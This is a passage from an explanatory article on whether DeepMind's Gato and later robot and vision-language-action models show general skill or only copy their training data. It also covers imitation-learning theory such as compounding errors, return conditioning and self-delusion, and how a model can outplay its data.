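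Sourbut proposed tests that would examine more of the network. A researcher could train a very simple classifier to identify the task from the vectors at each layer, and see whether its accuracy jumps at some layer. They could then distort the vectors or discard most of the information in them, and check whether the classifier still worked. They could also look for directions in the vectors that act as labels for particular tasks.

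These tests could locate the labels, but finding a label doesn't prove that the network uses it as a switch. A more informative test would disable the parts of the network that matter most for one task and measure the damage to the others. If Gato stores its skills separately, disabling the parts it uses for Pong should leave its block stacking almost intact. Damage to a shared ability to plan would affect both the box-pushing puzzles and the navigation tasks.

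On some new tasks, Gato had learned faster after training on text and photographs alone than from scratch. He suspected that most of this benefit came from learning to process images, and he also proposed training versions of Gato without image data to test this. He was surprised that the researchers had not done so, since they had suggested that photographs might help with DeepMind Lab's fairly natural-looking scenes.

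A model trained on unrelated data could learn a new task faster than a fresh one without carrying over any skill. New networks start with random weights, and some early training may only bring those weights into a range from which the network can learn efficiently, which Sourbut calls "burn-in". He had no good experiment for separating burn-in from a general ability to act, because both would look like a benefit from unrelated training.

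Many outside researchers can't run most of these tests, which require Gato's weights or enough computing power to train a similar model several times. The routing idea remains a plausible guess about how Gato works, but the published plot gives little reason to prefer it to the idea that the network is more integrated.

Some sceptics made a broader claim. A passage in Mother Jones' *The Long, Hype-Strewn Road to General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls Gato "an impressive way to fake general intelligence" and argues that AGI will need an entirely new approach to machine learning. The distillation reading doesn't go that far. Gato does play the games and stack the blocks, and a collection of copied skills could be useful whatever its relation to general intelligence. The lack of transfer in one small model also doesn't prove that larger models of the same kind will lack it.

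### Where the predictions differ

If a larger Gato scored higher on familiar tasks, that would not settle whether it only stored copies of existing policies. A larger network can copy its experts more accurately, so someone who holds that view should also expect the scores to rise. On the simplest version of the view, they would level off near the experts' scores, though whether imitation can do better than its data is a separate question.

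The views differ more clearly about new tasks. If Gato is a collection of copies, training it on hundreds of unrelated tasks should not make the next one easier to learn, and a specialist trained on the most similar task should remain the better starting point. If Gato is developing general skills, it should gradually become the better starting point as training tasks are added, even for new tasks that do not closely resemble any in the training data.

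A commenter on LessWrong suggested asking Gato to stack objects and compose a relevant poem. A script could load the stacking policy and then a language model, but the language model would have no information about what the arm had built unless someone supplied it. A network that had connected its skills might learn the combined task from very few examples. Failure would be weaker evidence than success, because Gato was already bad at poetry.

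Sourbut wanted many more held-out tasks, including some truly unlike the training data, because the researchers had held out only four, including one Atari game. He wrote that meaningful success on unfamiliar tasks would substantially change his mind.

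## Does training on more tasks and with more parameters produce general skill?

Reed and colleagues tested Gato on a few unfamiliar tasks, and other groups have since run similar but larger tests, mostly with robot arms.

A commenter in *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*, an online discussion about a possible successor, gave a useful definition of transfer. A model trained on many tasks shows transfer if it does better at one of them than the same model would have done with the same amount of practice on that task alone.

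The idea also works for new tasks. Write $S(D, n)$ for a model's score on a new task after pretraining on data $D$ and fine-tuning on $n$ demonstrations. The benefit of pretraining is

$$S(D, n) - S(\varnothing, n)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no pretraining. A store of copied policies could make this number large too. The two views of Gato disagree about

$$S(\text{everything}, n) - S(\text{related tasks}, n)$$

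or how much the unrelated data adds, which should be about zero for a store of copies, or negative if the extra tasks use up capacity.

### Three sizes of Gato

Reed and colleagues trained two smaller versions of Gato, with 79 million and 364 million parameters, alongside the full model with 1.18 billion. They expressed each model's scores as percentages of the expert's and averaged them within each domain, then across domains. After the same number of training tokens, the larger models scored clearly higher.

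The paper's claim that performance will rise with scale rests on three data points. They cover only tasks from the training data, where better copying would raise scores, as would more general skill. The full-size Gato averaged about 65% of expert performance over the twelve simulated domains with published scores, so better copying could have added up to about 35 points.

The comparison holds the amount of data fixed, but not the amount of computation. A model with fifteen times as many parameters does very roughly fifteen times as much computation per token. The curve therefore doesn't show whether enlarging the network was a better use of that computation than training the small one for longer.

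Gato's scores also varied widely around the average. It scored 93% in BabyAI, 91% in DeepMind Lab and 87% in Meta-World, but only 31% in the standard Atari games. In the Control Suite, it scored 64% when given measurements of the simulated body and 26% when given images instead. DeepMind Lab also uses images, but most of its levels barely change between episodes. Gato may have had the most to gain from a larger network in learning to act from varied images, though the published curve doesn't separate the domains.

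### Four tasks kept out of training

To test Gato on new tasks, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data. In the first, a cart has to move back and forth to swing a pole upright. The second is an assembly task for Meta-World's simulated arm. In the third, set in DeepMind Lab, the player must collect green apples before a gold one. The fourth is the Atari game Boxing.

DeepMind's researchers had hoped that a demonstration in the prompt would be enough for Gato to adapt to a new task, but in early tests on new environments it made no significant difference. Gato's short context window could explain this, so the failure is weak evidence about what Gato could infer from a longer demonstration.

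DeepMind's researchers fine-tuned Gato on each new task, using between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations. To save computing power, they used the 364-million-parameter version. They compared four starting points: a model pretrained on all the data, one pretrained only on data from the new task's domain, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with no pretraining.

| New task | Best starting point | Effect of text and images alone |
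|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Everything, followed by same domain | No benefit |
| Assembly | Everything, slightly ahead of same domain | Worse than no pretraining |
| Apple collecting | Everything and same domain about equal | Better than no pretraining |
| Boxing | No pretraining | No benefit |

The first two rows are the best evidence in the paper that Gato did more than memorise its training data. Data from other domains helped with the cart and pole, and to a lesser extent with assembly, even though the model had already been trained on many tasks in the same domain. Text and images did not help on their own, so the gain probably came from other control tasks, where learning to move one simulated body may have helped the model move another.

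The results on the apple-collecting task fit Sourbut's guess that much of the transfer came from learning to process images. But pretraining on DeepMind Lab alone brought the score close to the maximum of 19, which left little room for other data to improve it.

The Boxing result is harder to explain. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game's images look too different from the rest of the data. But the model pretrained only on Atari had trained on dozens of other games and still did no better than a network with no pretraining. Reed and colleagues cite earlier research that also found little in common between randomly chosen Atari games, which differ in controls and strategy as well as appearance. Transfer between Atari games is possible, though. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned five unseen games faster after training on 41 others, using far more recorded play per game than Gato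 had.

The results also depend on generous scoring. During each fine-tuning run, the researchers tested the model every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, with 10 episodes per test, then smoothed the scores and reported the highest. They therefore used about 1,000 test episodes to find the best point to stop training, even for a model that had learned from a single demonstration. All four starting points were scored the same way, so the comparison between them is fair, but teaching a real robot a task this way would take a lot of testing on top of the few demonstrations.

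Each of the four tasks also came from a domain with many other tasks in Gato's training data, and none involved a new kind of world or instruction.

### New shapes and a new colour order

A fifth test used the block-stacking robot. Without fine-tuning, Gato had stacked unfamiliar shapes about as well as a model trained only on stacking. Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned it on demonstrations with those shapes. With ten episodes, or a little over three minutes of robot time, it matched the policy they call the expert. It did best with 100 or 1,000 episodes, beating the expert, and slightly worse with 5,000.

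The critic on LessWrong objected to this comparison because the expert, which produced Gato's stacking data, had apparently never practised with the test shapes. The researchers also included a more demanding comparison, an offline reinforcement learning policy trained on 35,000 episodes with the test shapes, and they treat its performance as an upper bound.

In simulation, larger versions of Gato needed fewer episodes to adapt. The smallest was clearly the worst, and the middle one's performance fell when it had only one demonstration, because it overfitted. This is better evidence that scale helps than average performance on the training tasks, because the models had to learn to handle new shapes, though the task itself was familiar.

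An appendix compares starting points for the same task, again in simulation with the 364-million-parameter model. The model pretrained only on block stacking did best overall. It matched the offline reinforcement learning policy after one fine-tuning episode and beat it with more. Even a model pretrained only on the Control Suite, which contains no block stacking, beat the one pretrained on everything with no fine-tuning or a lot of it. Reed and colleagues conclude that Gato may not have used what it learned from text when adapting to the robot.

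Pretraining on everything beat pretraining on the same domain in two of the five tests, roughly tied with it in one and lost to it in one. In the fifth, Boxing, neither helped. The robot results give some support to the critic who thought that training on similar tasks would work best, but the cart and pole results do not.

Gato learned a new robot task far better than a model trained from scratch. In all of Gato's robot data, the arm put the red block on the blue one. The new task was to put the blue block on the green one, with shapes that were also missing from the training data. A person controlled the arm with a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. The model trained from scratch succeeded in 1 of 200 attempts, or 0.5%. Under its control, the arm usually moved towards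 the blue block, and sometimes picked it up and put it on the green one, but the stack almost never held.

Gato had clearly learned something reusable, such as how to grasp and release blocks so that they stay in place. But the result shows only that pretraining was better than no pretraining. Reed and colleagues report no comparable test of a model pretrained only on red-on-blue stacking, and such a model would also have learned those skills.

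### RoboCat's training on related tasks

*RoboCat* describes DeepMind's next generalist, which allows a closely related comparison. The model has Gato's architecture and the same 1.18 billion parameters, but its policy was trained only on robot arms. In simulation and on real robots, it learned 240 task variations, such as stacking blocks, building towers, lifting fruit and fitting gears onto pegs.

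The researchers also trained a limited version of RoboCat on 98 of these variations, all involving building structures from blocks or gears. With the same 500 real demonstrations, it learned to put the blue shape on the green one with 88% success, compared with Gato's 60%. The comparison isn't quite fair to either model, because Gato was also fine-tuned on simulated episodes of the new task, while the limited RoboCat had apparently trained with these shapes before. RoboCat also used a different image encoder and received a picture of the goal. Still, the result doesn't suggest that training on Atari games and web pages was important to Gato's success.

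Before fine-tuning, the limited model had a 0% success rate on the real blue-on-green task. It had stacked hundreds of thousands of blocks in one colour order but could not switch to another when given a picture of the finished stack. In simulation, it made the switch with one type of arm but not with another. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations from the real arm, it succeeded 82% of the time, so it had already learned most of the necessary movements but needed examples to apply them to the new goal.

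The full RoboCat did better than the limited version on the tasks both had learned, and it adapted better to new ones, such as putting fruit into a bowl. *RoboCat* presents this as positive transfer from a wider range of tasks, a more encouraging result than most of Gato's. But much of the added data was closely related to the tasks being tested. The limited model had trained on 4 variations of stacking with a real arm, while the full model had trained on 92 for stacking red on blue alone. The full model had also lifted fruit before it learned to put fruit into a bowl. The commenter's definition requires the amount of practice at the task to stay fixed, but some of the extra data was practice at nearly the same task.

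General skill had limits even within robotics. A new arm with a three-fingered hand had twice as many controls as any arm in the training data, and the limited model could not use it before fine-tuning. The full model lifted a gear with this hand 56% of the time after 500 demonstrations and 86% after 1,000. On a toddler's puzzle that involves fitting wooden shapes into matching holes, it succeeded only 13% of the time after 1,000 demonstrations per task.

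On the five original sets of blocks, where all the models had trained on the test shapes, RoboCat averaged 80%, Gato 78% and the stacking-only clone 79%. Neither RoboCat, a generalist across robot tasks, nor the broader Gato gained much from its other tasks when it had already trained extensively on stacking.

Model size mattered more on harder tasks. A RoboCat with 364 million parameters matched the full model at stacking in simulation but did much worse at building towers. This agrees with Gato's scaling results, though the evidence again comes mostly from tasks the models were trained on.

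RoboCat was not a test of a much larger Gato. In 2022, Demis Hassabis had said that DeepMind was already scaling Gato up, and people in *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* predicted the result. One gave a 75% chance that the next version would have between 5 billion and 50 billion parameters, and a 70% chance that the paper would show transfer on most tasks. The same person was 90% confident that it would still play unfamiliar Atari games worse than people do. Another commenter later guessed with high confidence that the scaled-up Gato would be Google's Gemini, but by Gwern's account the shift to Gemini had ended the Gato research. Either way, Gemini's scores can't be used to determine how a larger network trained with Gato's method and data would have performed.

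### The shortage of recorded actions

A much larger Gato would have needed more data, and recordings of actions are hard to find. The web has vast amounts of text and photographs but no comparable collection of robot commands. Less than a thousandth of Gato's 1.5 trillion tokens of control data came from a real robot. The 15,700 real episodes, at 20 seconds each, amount to about 87 hours with a single type of arm.

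Reed and colleagues admit that the lack of a web-scale dataset for control tasks "may seem at first to be problematic", and list several possible sources of data. Once someone has built a simulator and trained an expert agent in it, the agent can generate almost unlimited recordings of good quality. Online games and cars already record what people do. YouTube and Twitch hold enormous amounts of video of people acting, but the videos don't include the button presses or motor commands, so a model would have to learn the actions some other way.

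Each data source solves only part of the problem. A simulator can provide more episodes, but only of tasks that someone has already built and an expert can already do. Recordings from a car don't contain the finger movements needed to pick up a cup. More tokens of this kind would help a larger network copy its experts, but general skill depends more on training on a wider range of tasks, and that data is harder to obtain.

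*RoboCat* describes a way to collect real data with less human work, though people still had to control the robot by hand to demonstrate each new skill. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a few hundred of these demonstrations, let it practise the task on its own, and added the recordings to the training data for the next generalist. To reduce the work of resetting the table, they used tasks that undo one another, such as putting a gear on a peg and taking it off. In a smaller experiment, adding these recordings to the human demonstrations improved success on all four tasks tested.

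Gato learned text, images and control together from random weights. Robotics researchers have also since turned to vision-language-action models, which start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text and then learn to output robot actions. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example and, like Gato, represented actions as tokens. In the same year, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from many kinds of robots. Researchers hope that general knowledge about objects and language will come from the web, so that the scarce robot data is needed only for learning movement.

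Many newer models also produce actions differently. Gato picked each motor command from 1,024 numbered bins. In flow matching, a network learns to turn random noise into a whole series of future actions, called a chunk. Suppose $A$ is a recorded chunk and $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size. Training mixes them,

$$A^{\tau} = (1 - \tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to predict the direction $A - \epsilon$ from the noisy mixture, the camera images and the instruction. If the recorded command for one motor is 0.6 and the noise is −0.2, the direction is 0.8. At run time, a perfect prediction would carry the value from −0.2 to 0.6 in four steps of 0.2. The network does this for every motor and every moment in the chunk at once, so it doesn't need a separate pass for each action.

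These models contain much more knowledge about the world than Gato did, but their training data is still imbalanced. According to *Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, their broad knowledge of images and language comes from large and diverse data, while their robot actions still depend on "comparatively limited robot interaction data".

### When data from other robots does harm

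If more varied tasks produce general skill, adding more kinds of robots should help too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, tested this by pretraining the same model on four increasingly broad mixtures of data. The model combined a vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters with a smaller network that generates actions.

The narrowest mixture used selected parts of Open X-Embodiment. The next added recordings from other real robots, and the third added simulated ones. The widest also included recordings that describe the angle of each of the robot's joints instead of the position of its hand. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on two collections of simulated tasks: LIBERO, with 5 demonstrations per task, and the more varied kitchens of RoboCasa, with 50. In one version of the LIBERO test, they left the vision-language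 part unchanged during fine-tuning. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Robot data in pretraining | LIBERO, vision-language part fixed | LIBERO, all weights trained | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 81.9 | 45.1 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 77.3 | 86.4 | 54.7 |
| Plus other real robots | 73.8 | 84.0 | 48.8 |
| Plus simulated robots | 72.1 | 83.7 | 49.6 |
| Plus joint-angle data | 75.1 | 84.5 | 50.0 |

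Pretraining on any of the mixtures worked better than no robot pretraining, and the narrowest mixture was best in every column. So pretraining on robot data helped with new tasks, but more varied data helped less. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to interference between recordings with different structures.

Part of the drop may have come from too little training rather than from the variety of the data. The standard recipe has 240,000 training steps with 256 examples each, or about 61 million examples, while the widest mixture contains about 180 million even after the largest sources were thinned out. If every mixture was trained for the same number of steps, the model saw fewer examples from the Open X-Embodiment recordings when the mixture was wider. Gato's poor Atari scores may have a similar explanation.

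The researchers also tested the models on a real arm, with tasks such as stacking bowls and watering a plant. The robot's operator didn't know which model was in control, which matters because an operator's small adjustments can favour one model. All four pretrained models did much better than the one without robot pretraining. Adding simulated recordings reduced performance on three of the four tasks, which is consistent with the simulation results, though there were only 10 trials per task.

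Transfer also depended on how actions were measured. If two robot arms on different sides of a table make the same movement toward a cup, their actions look different when measured from a fixed point in the room, but can look the same when measured from each hand's own position and direction. Robot pretraining raised the RoboCasa score by 4.9 points with hand-based measurements, but lowered it by 0.1 points with one of the room-based versions.

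Gato had no such common description of the bodies it controlled. It received each body's measurements and commands in their own format and had to learn any similarities between them during training. This made new tasks easy to add, which was the purpose of the design. But it may also have hidden much of what the tasks had in common. If so, Gato's weak transfer was partly a result of its data format.

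### Familiar scores and unfamiliar tasks

Vision-language-action models now do very well on some standard tests, but the tests usually resemble tasks the models were trained on. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of these models on new simulated tasks without further training. It tested each ability with a pair of tasks, one close to familiar conditions and one further from them.

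The models averaged 32.9% on the familiar versions and 7.2% on the others. One of them, SimpleVLA-RL, has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO but scored 8.0% across both versions. The models did worst on unfamiliar tasks that required combining several abilities, where they averaged 2.8% and nine of them scored zero. Reed and colleagues had hoped language would provide this sort of ability, which they described as "combinatorial generalization to new behaviors".

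Small changes to the surroundings also hurt performance. When Xiao and colleagues combined different kinds of changes, the average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one kind to 2.9 with three. A policy that had learned what a task required should have coped better, at least when the changes didn't affect what the robot had to do.

The researchers then used these failures to choose extra training data for $\pi_{0.5}$, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its score for new tasks rose by 72.4 points on scenarios held out of the fine-tuning data. So the model had the capacity to do many of these tasks but had lacked suitable examples. This supports the idea that pretraining is a good starting point, but not the stronger claim that broad training alone gives a model the general skill to do new tasks without examples.

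### A larger model behind the robot

DeepMind kept Gato small because it had to send a robot a command every 50 milliseconds. Newer models are less constrained by speed because they produce several actions at a time, so researchers can test whether a much larger network helps.

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters, to a robot policy. The model only processed the camera images and the instruction. A separate network learned to convert the model's internal vectors into actions by flow matching. For comparison, they repeated this with vision-language models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, using the same demonstrations and action network design.

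The weights of the vision-language models stayed fixed during robot training. Any advantage of one model over another must therefore come from what it had already learned or from how well its vectors suited the action network.

The largest model had the highest average in every simulated benchmark. On one set of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 87.8% of the time with 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model reached 85.6% with 50. In RoboCasa's unfamiliar kitchens, it reached 54.9% with 100 demonstrations per task, compared with 43% to 46% for the others. Its lead was smaller with 30 demonstrations, so in this case its earlier training did not simply make up for a lack of robot data.

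The most relevant test changed the objects or surroundings of LIBERO tasks without retraining the models. The largest model succeeded 45.1% of the time, a substantial gain over the smaller ones, none of which exceeded 31.3%. Before the changes, the largest model had averaged 96.1%.

It is less clear that size caused the gain, because DeepSeek's model also differs from the others in architecture and training data. Comparing two sizes of Qwen3-VL comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Going from 2 to 32 billion parameters raised the ordinary LIBERO average from 91.2% to 93.6%, but success on the changed tasks fell from 29.3% to 22.8%. The larger version coped better with changed objects but much worse with changed surroundings, which one would not expect if size alone produced general skill.

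Yu and colleagues also tested the policies on a real two-armed robot that had to plug in a charger. The largest model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the 2-billion-parameter model in 4 of 10. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. All the researchers have ties to Galbot, a robotics company, so an independent replication would be valuable.

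Speed was less of an obstacle than it had been for Gato. The largest policy took a median of 216 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions in simulation, compared with 115 for a small one. In the LIBERO tests, each chunk contained 16 actions, and the policy carried out 8 before computing the next chunk. At Gato's rate of 20 commands a second, 8 actions would last 400 milliseconds, which is long enough to compute another chunk. The large model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the policy needs only the first half of its layers, which reduces the computation. It still required four high-end processors, while each of the smaller models ran on one.

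Training on text and images alone didn't help Gato, or even hurt it, on two new tasks that didn't involve images, and there was little sign that text helped it with the robot. In 2026, by contrast, a model trained for general vision and language work, with its weights left unchanged, was a better basis for learning robot tasks than the smaller models. The difference could come from the amount and quality of that earlier training, the network's size, or both, since Gato was small and had little such training.

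Yu and colleagues also describe recent studies in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, controlled robots more directly. It produced actions, handled objects and used physical feedback to improve its behaviour without any change to its weights. Its ability apparently came mostly from broad training rather than robot demonstrations. Repeated reasoning made each decision slow and costly, but improving from feedback with fixed weights is closer to the adaptation that Reed and colleagues originally wanted from Gato.

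## Can a model trained on recorded behaviour do better than its data?

On most of its tasks, Gato scored below the agents it copied. Better copying could at most bring it level with them, unless an imitator can outperform the behaviour in its data. Several theoretical results explain why a predictor tends to do worse than the recorded behaviour once it acts. Researchers have also built predictors that did better than their recordings, mostly by using the predictions differently from Gato.

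### How small mistakes add up

A clone's mistakes can compound, as in the Pong example. Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the episode's length.

Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and every bad step costs at most 1. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\epsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers, so $t\epsilon$ is also the most it can lose on average at that step. Over $T$ steps this adds up to

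$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\epsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\epsilon \le T^2\epsilon$$

An episode twice as long can therefore cost about four times as much.

Some tasks come close to this worst case. One example is a series of yes-or-no answers in which each correct answer depends on the one before. After one slip, every answer is wrong until a second slip corrects it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula that gives about 284 expected mistakes for 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand. A model that always received the correct previous answer would make about one mistake.

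Their remedy, DAgger, lets the clone act and queries the expert for the action it would have taken in each situation the clone reached. It adds these actions to the data, trains a new clone on all the data so far, and repeats the process. The clone then learns to recover from its own mistakes. If a mistake adds at most $u$ to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the loss grows only with $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the clone gets into. Most of Gato's experts were programs, so DeepMind could in principle have queried them in this way, but Reed and colleagues trained Gato only on recordings.

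Later theory is more favourable to models that choose among discrete actions, such as button presses. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe recent work in which, under some conditions, longer episodes need not make a clone perform worse at all if it is trained, as Gato was, with a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action.

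Their own results for continuous actions, such as motor forces, are much worse. They study machines so stable that the effect of a push dies away by itself, and experts that act smoothly and predictably. Even here, the errors of a smooth and deterministic clone can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grew by 10% per step would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

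The proof uses two machines whose recordings are too similar to tell them apart reliably. The corrections each machine needs would destabilise the other. A controller that did nothing would be safe on both, but it would not match the expert's recorded actions. Any clone that does match them will destabilise one of the machines. In the researchers' simulation of such a machine, doing nothing produced larger errors at first but eventually beat every learned policy.

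This theorem applies to clones that respond only to the current state and add, at most, the same random noise everywhere, so it does not cover Gato directly. Gato also used earlier steps, and it drew each motor command from a probability distribution whose shape could vary with the situation. In the simulations, policies with more flexible distributions did better than an ordinary clone, and policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better still. The action chunks of newer robot models therefore have an advantage besides speed.

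If the machine is unstable, like a pole that has to be balanced, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert's path can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works when the recordings spread widely enough around that path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies changes to the policy's output and to data collection, on the grounds that a different learning procedure cannot solve the problem. DeepMind recorded many of Gato's experts while they were still learning, which probably gave the data more spread than flawless demonstrations would have had.

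### Asking for a lucky result

In games of chance, requesting a high return can make a model play worse than a clone.

Suppose a player has two choices. A safe action always pays 1, and a gamble pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise 0, so it pays 0.5 on average. The recordings contain equal numbers of each. If a person requests a return of 5, the model predicts the action that accompanied such a return in the data:

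$$P(\text{gamble} \mid 5) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

Every recording that paid 5 was a gamble, so the model always gambles and averages 0.5. A clone trained without the payoffs would gamble half the time and average 0.75. More data would not help, because the model already predicts correctly what a player who won 5 had probably done. The person needed to know which action pays best on average, and that prediction doesn't tell them.

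Requesting a reward of 1 would solve this version, since only the safe action ever gives exactly 1. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game where that request fails too. The safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. When asked for 1, the model takes the gamble a third of the time, and its average reward is −0.17.

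In some games, no requested score will make the model choose the best action. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every game ends with a score of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. As an illustration, suppose the good action wins 90% of games and the bad action wins 10%, but the recorded player chose the bad action 90% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded wins, so a model asked for a win chooses each action half the time. It wins 50% of games, when always choosing the good action would win 90%.

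They also prove when the method does work. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that an action has anything but its usual result, and $\alpha$ the smallest probability, for any starting state, that a recorded episode earned the requested return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of $H$ steps, the model falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

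on average, as long as the program lowers the request by each reward received. Without chance, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the model gets what the person asked for, provided that some recorded episode did.

Meeting that condition can require a huge amount of data. If a high return takes ten good actions in a row and the recorded player has a one in ten chance of taking each, only one episode in ten billion will contain all ten. A temporal-difference method can learn the value of each step separately, so it needs recordings of each good action but not of all ten in the same episode. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return conditioning alone is unlikely to be a general solution.

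These failures barely appeared in the original tests of Decision Transformer, because Atari games and simulated robots involve little chance. Paster and colleagues therefore compared methods on their gambling game, Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and the number puzzle 2048. The best possible average score in each is 1.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
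| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER, their own method, sorts recordings into groups whose members differ in luck but not in how the player behaved. It labels each recording with its group's average return, then trains a return-conditioned model on those labels. In the gamble, one group would contain all the gambles, including the wins, with the label 0.5. The safe plays would be labelled 1, so a model asked for 1 would play safe. Users can still request a result, but the method needs a reliable way to separate luck from skill. Averaged over three training runs, models trained with the learned groups came close to the maximum return in two of the three tasks.

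Gato received no requested return, but the filter on its data could still keep some episodes that succeeded by luck. Suppose the recorded agent first tried both actions equally and ended up always playing safe, so its expert return was 1. Among the early recordings, a filter that required at least 80% of the expert return would keep all the safe plays and the one gamble in ten that paid 5. A model trained to imitate these recordings would gamble about 9% of the time. This is a much smaller error than always gambling, and it would matter little in the nearly predictable games and simulations that made up most of Gato's data.

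### When a model mistakes its own guess for evidence

Self-delusion can mislead a predictor even if it has unlimited data and predicts the recordings perfectly. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), the year before Gato. Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas worked on both papers.

Their simplest example has the same structure as the puzzle about a coin hidden in one of two boxes, where the model treats its own guess as proof of where the coin is.

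Suppose an expert is recorded playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model has to imitate the expert without knowing which machine is best.

Suppose it tries machine 3 and gets nothing. That should make machine 3 less likely to be the best one:

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 8\%$$

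But the model also counts its own choice as if the expert had made it, and an expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 33\%$$

The model's estimate for machine 3 began at 20%, so it has risen after a loss on that machine. In one simulation by Ortega and colleagues, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 turns and won five times, without ever trying the best machine. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs they show. When they stopped counting the model's own choices as evidence and used only the payouts, the model mostly played the best machine by the end of all three runs.

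The correction is easy here because the researchers wrote down both the expert's behaviour and the hidden fact behind it, whereas Gato had only recordings. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn not to treat its own actions as evidence about the hidden fact if an expert who knows that fact keeps supplying the right action while the model acts, a procedure that resembles DAgger. Recordings do not contain those correct actions, because they show what the expert did after its own actions and not after the model's. The researchers called learning such a policy from recordings alone an open problem.

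Return conditioning can fail for the same reason. A person who requests a return of 5 in the gambling game has only chosen a number, but the model treats that number as evidence of how the gamble will turn out.

The demonstration in Gato's prompt helps with part of the problem. An expert chose those actions, so the model can correctly use them as evidence about the task. But a demonstration from another episode can't show where the target is in a new BabyAI grid, and it soon drops out of Gato's context window. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible when observations reveal the hidden facts, as an Atari screen usually does.

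### Joining good parts of different recordings

An imitator can do better than its data if it combines the good parts of several imperfect recordings. Plain return conditioning rarely does this. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, attribute the limit to how a program chooses the return it requests from the model. If the program starts with a return that some recording achieved and then subtracts each reward, the model can at best match the best recording.

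The new method drops the subtraction. A second model learns the highest return reached from each situation in any recording, and the program requests that return. In the earlier example of two walks that pass through C, the program requests the better of the two results at C and completes a short route that appears in neither walk.

The second model also learns by supervised training, so the method needs no temporal-difference estimates. Liu and colleagues prove that its policy is at least as good as any that subtracts rewards in the usual way. The method beat Decision Transformer in simulated movement and maze tasks. An extended version that looks several steps ahead can reach the best policy the data supports.

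Requesting the highest recorded return makes sense only if skill produced it. In the gambling game, the highest return of 5 came from luck, so requesting it would repeat the original mistake. Recombining recordings and allowing for luck are separate problems, and a method needs to solve both before people can rely on it where chance plays a large part.

### Playing better than every recorded player

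A model trained on recordings of many people can play better than any one of them if they share a goal and make different mistakes. Suppose the recordings come from a crowd of chess players, and in some position 60% of them find the best move and 10% choose each of four bad ones. Gato chose its actions by sampling from its predictions. A model that did the same, and predicted the players perfectly, would play the best move in that position 60% of the time. If it always took the most probable move instead, it would play the best one every time.

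There are intermediate settings, controlled by a number called the temperature, $\tau$:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for move $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that the program plays it. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the best move's probability in this position rises from 60% to 90%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature nears 0.

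Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this by training transformers to predict moves in online chess games between players below a certain rating. The model whose data stopped at a rating of 1,000 played at about 1,500 when its moves were sampled at low temperature. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95%. The model received no rewards and did no search, so it surpassed every player in its data through prediction alone.

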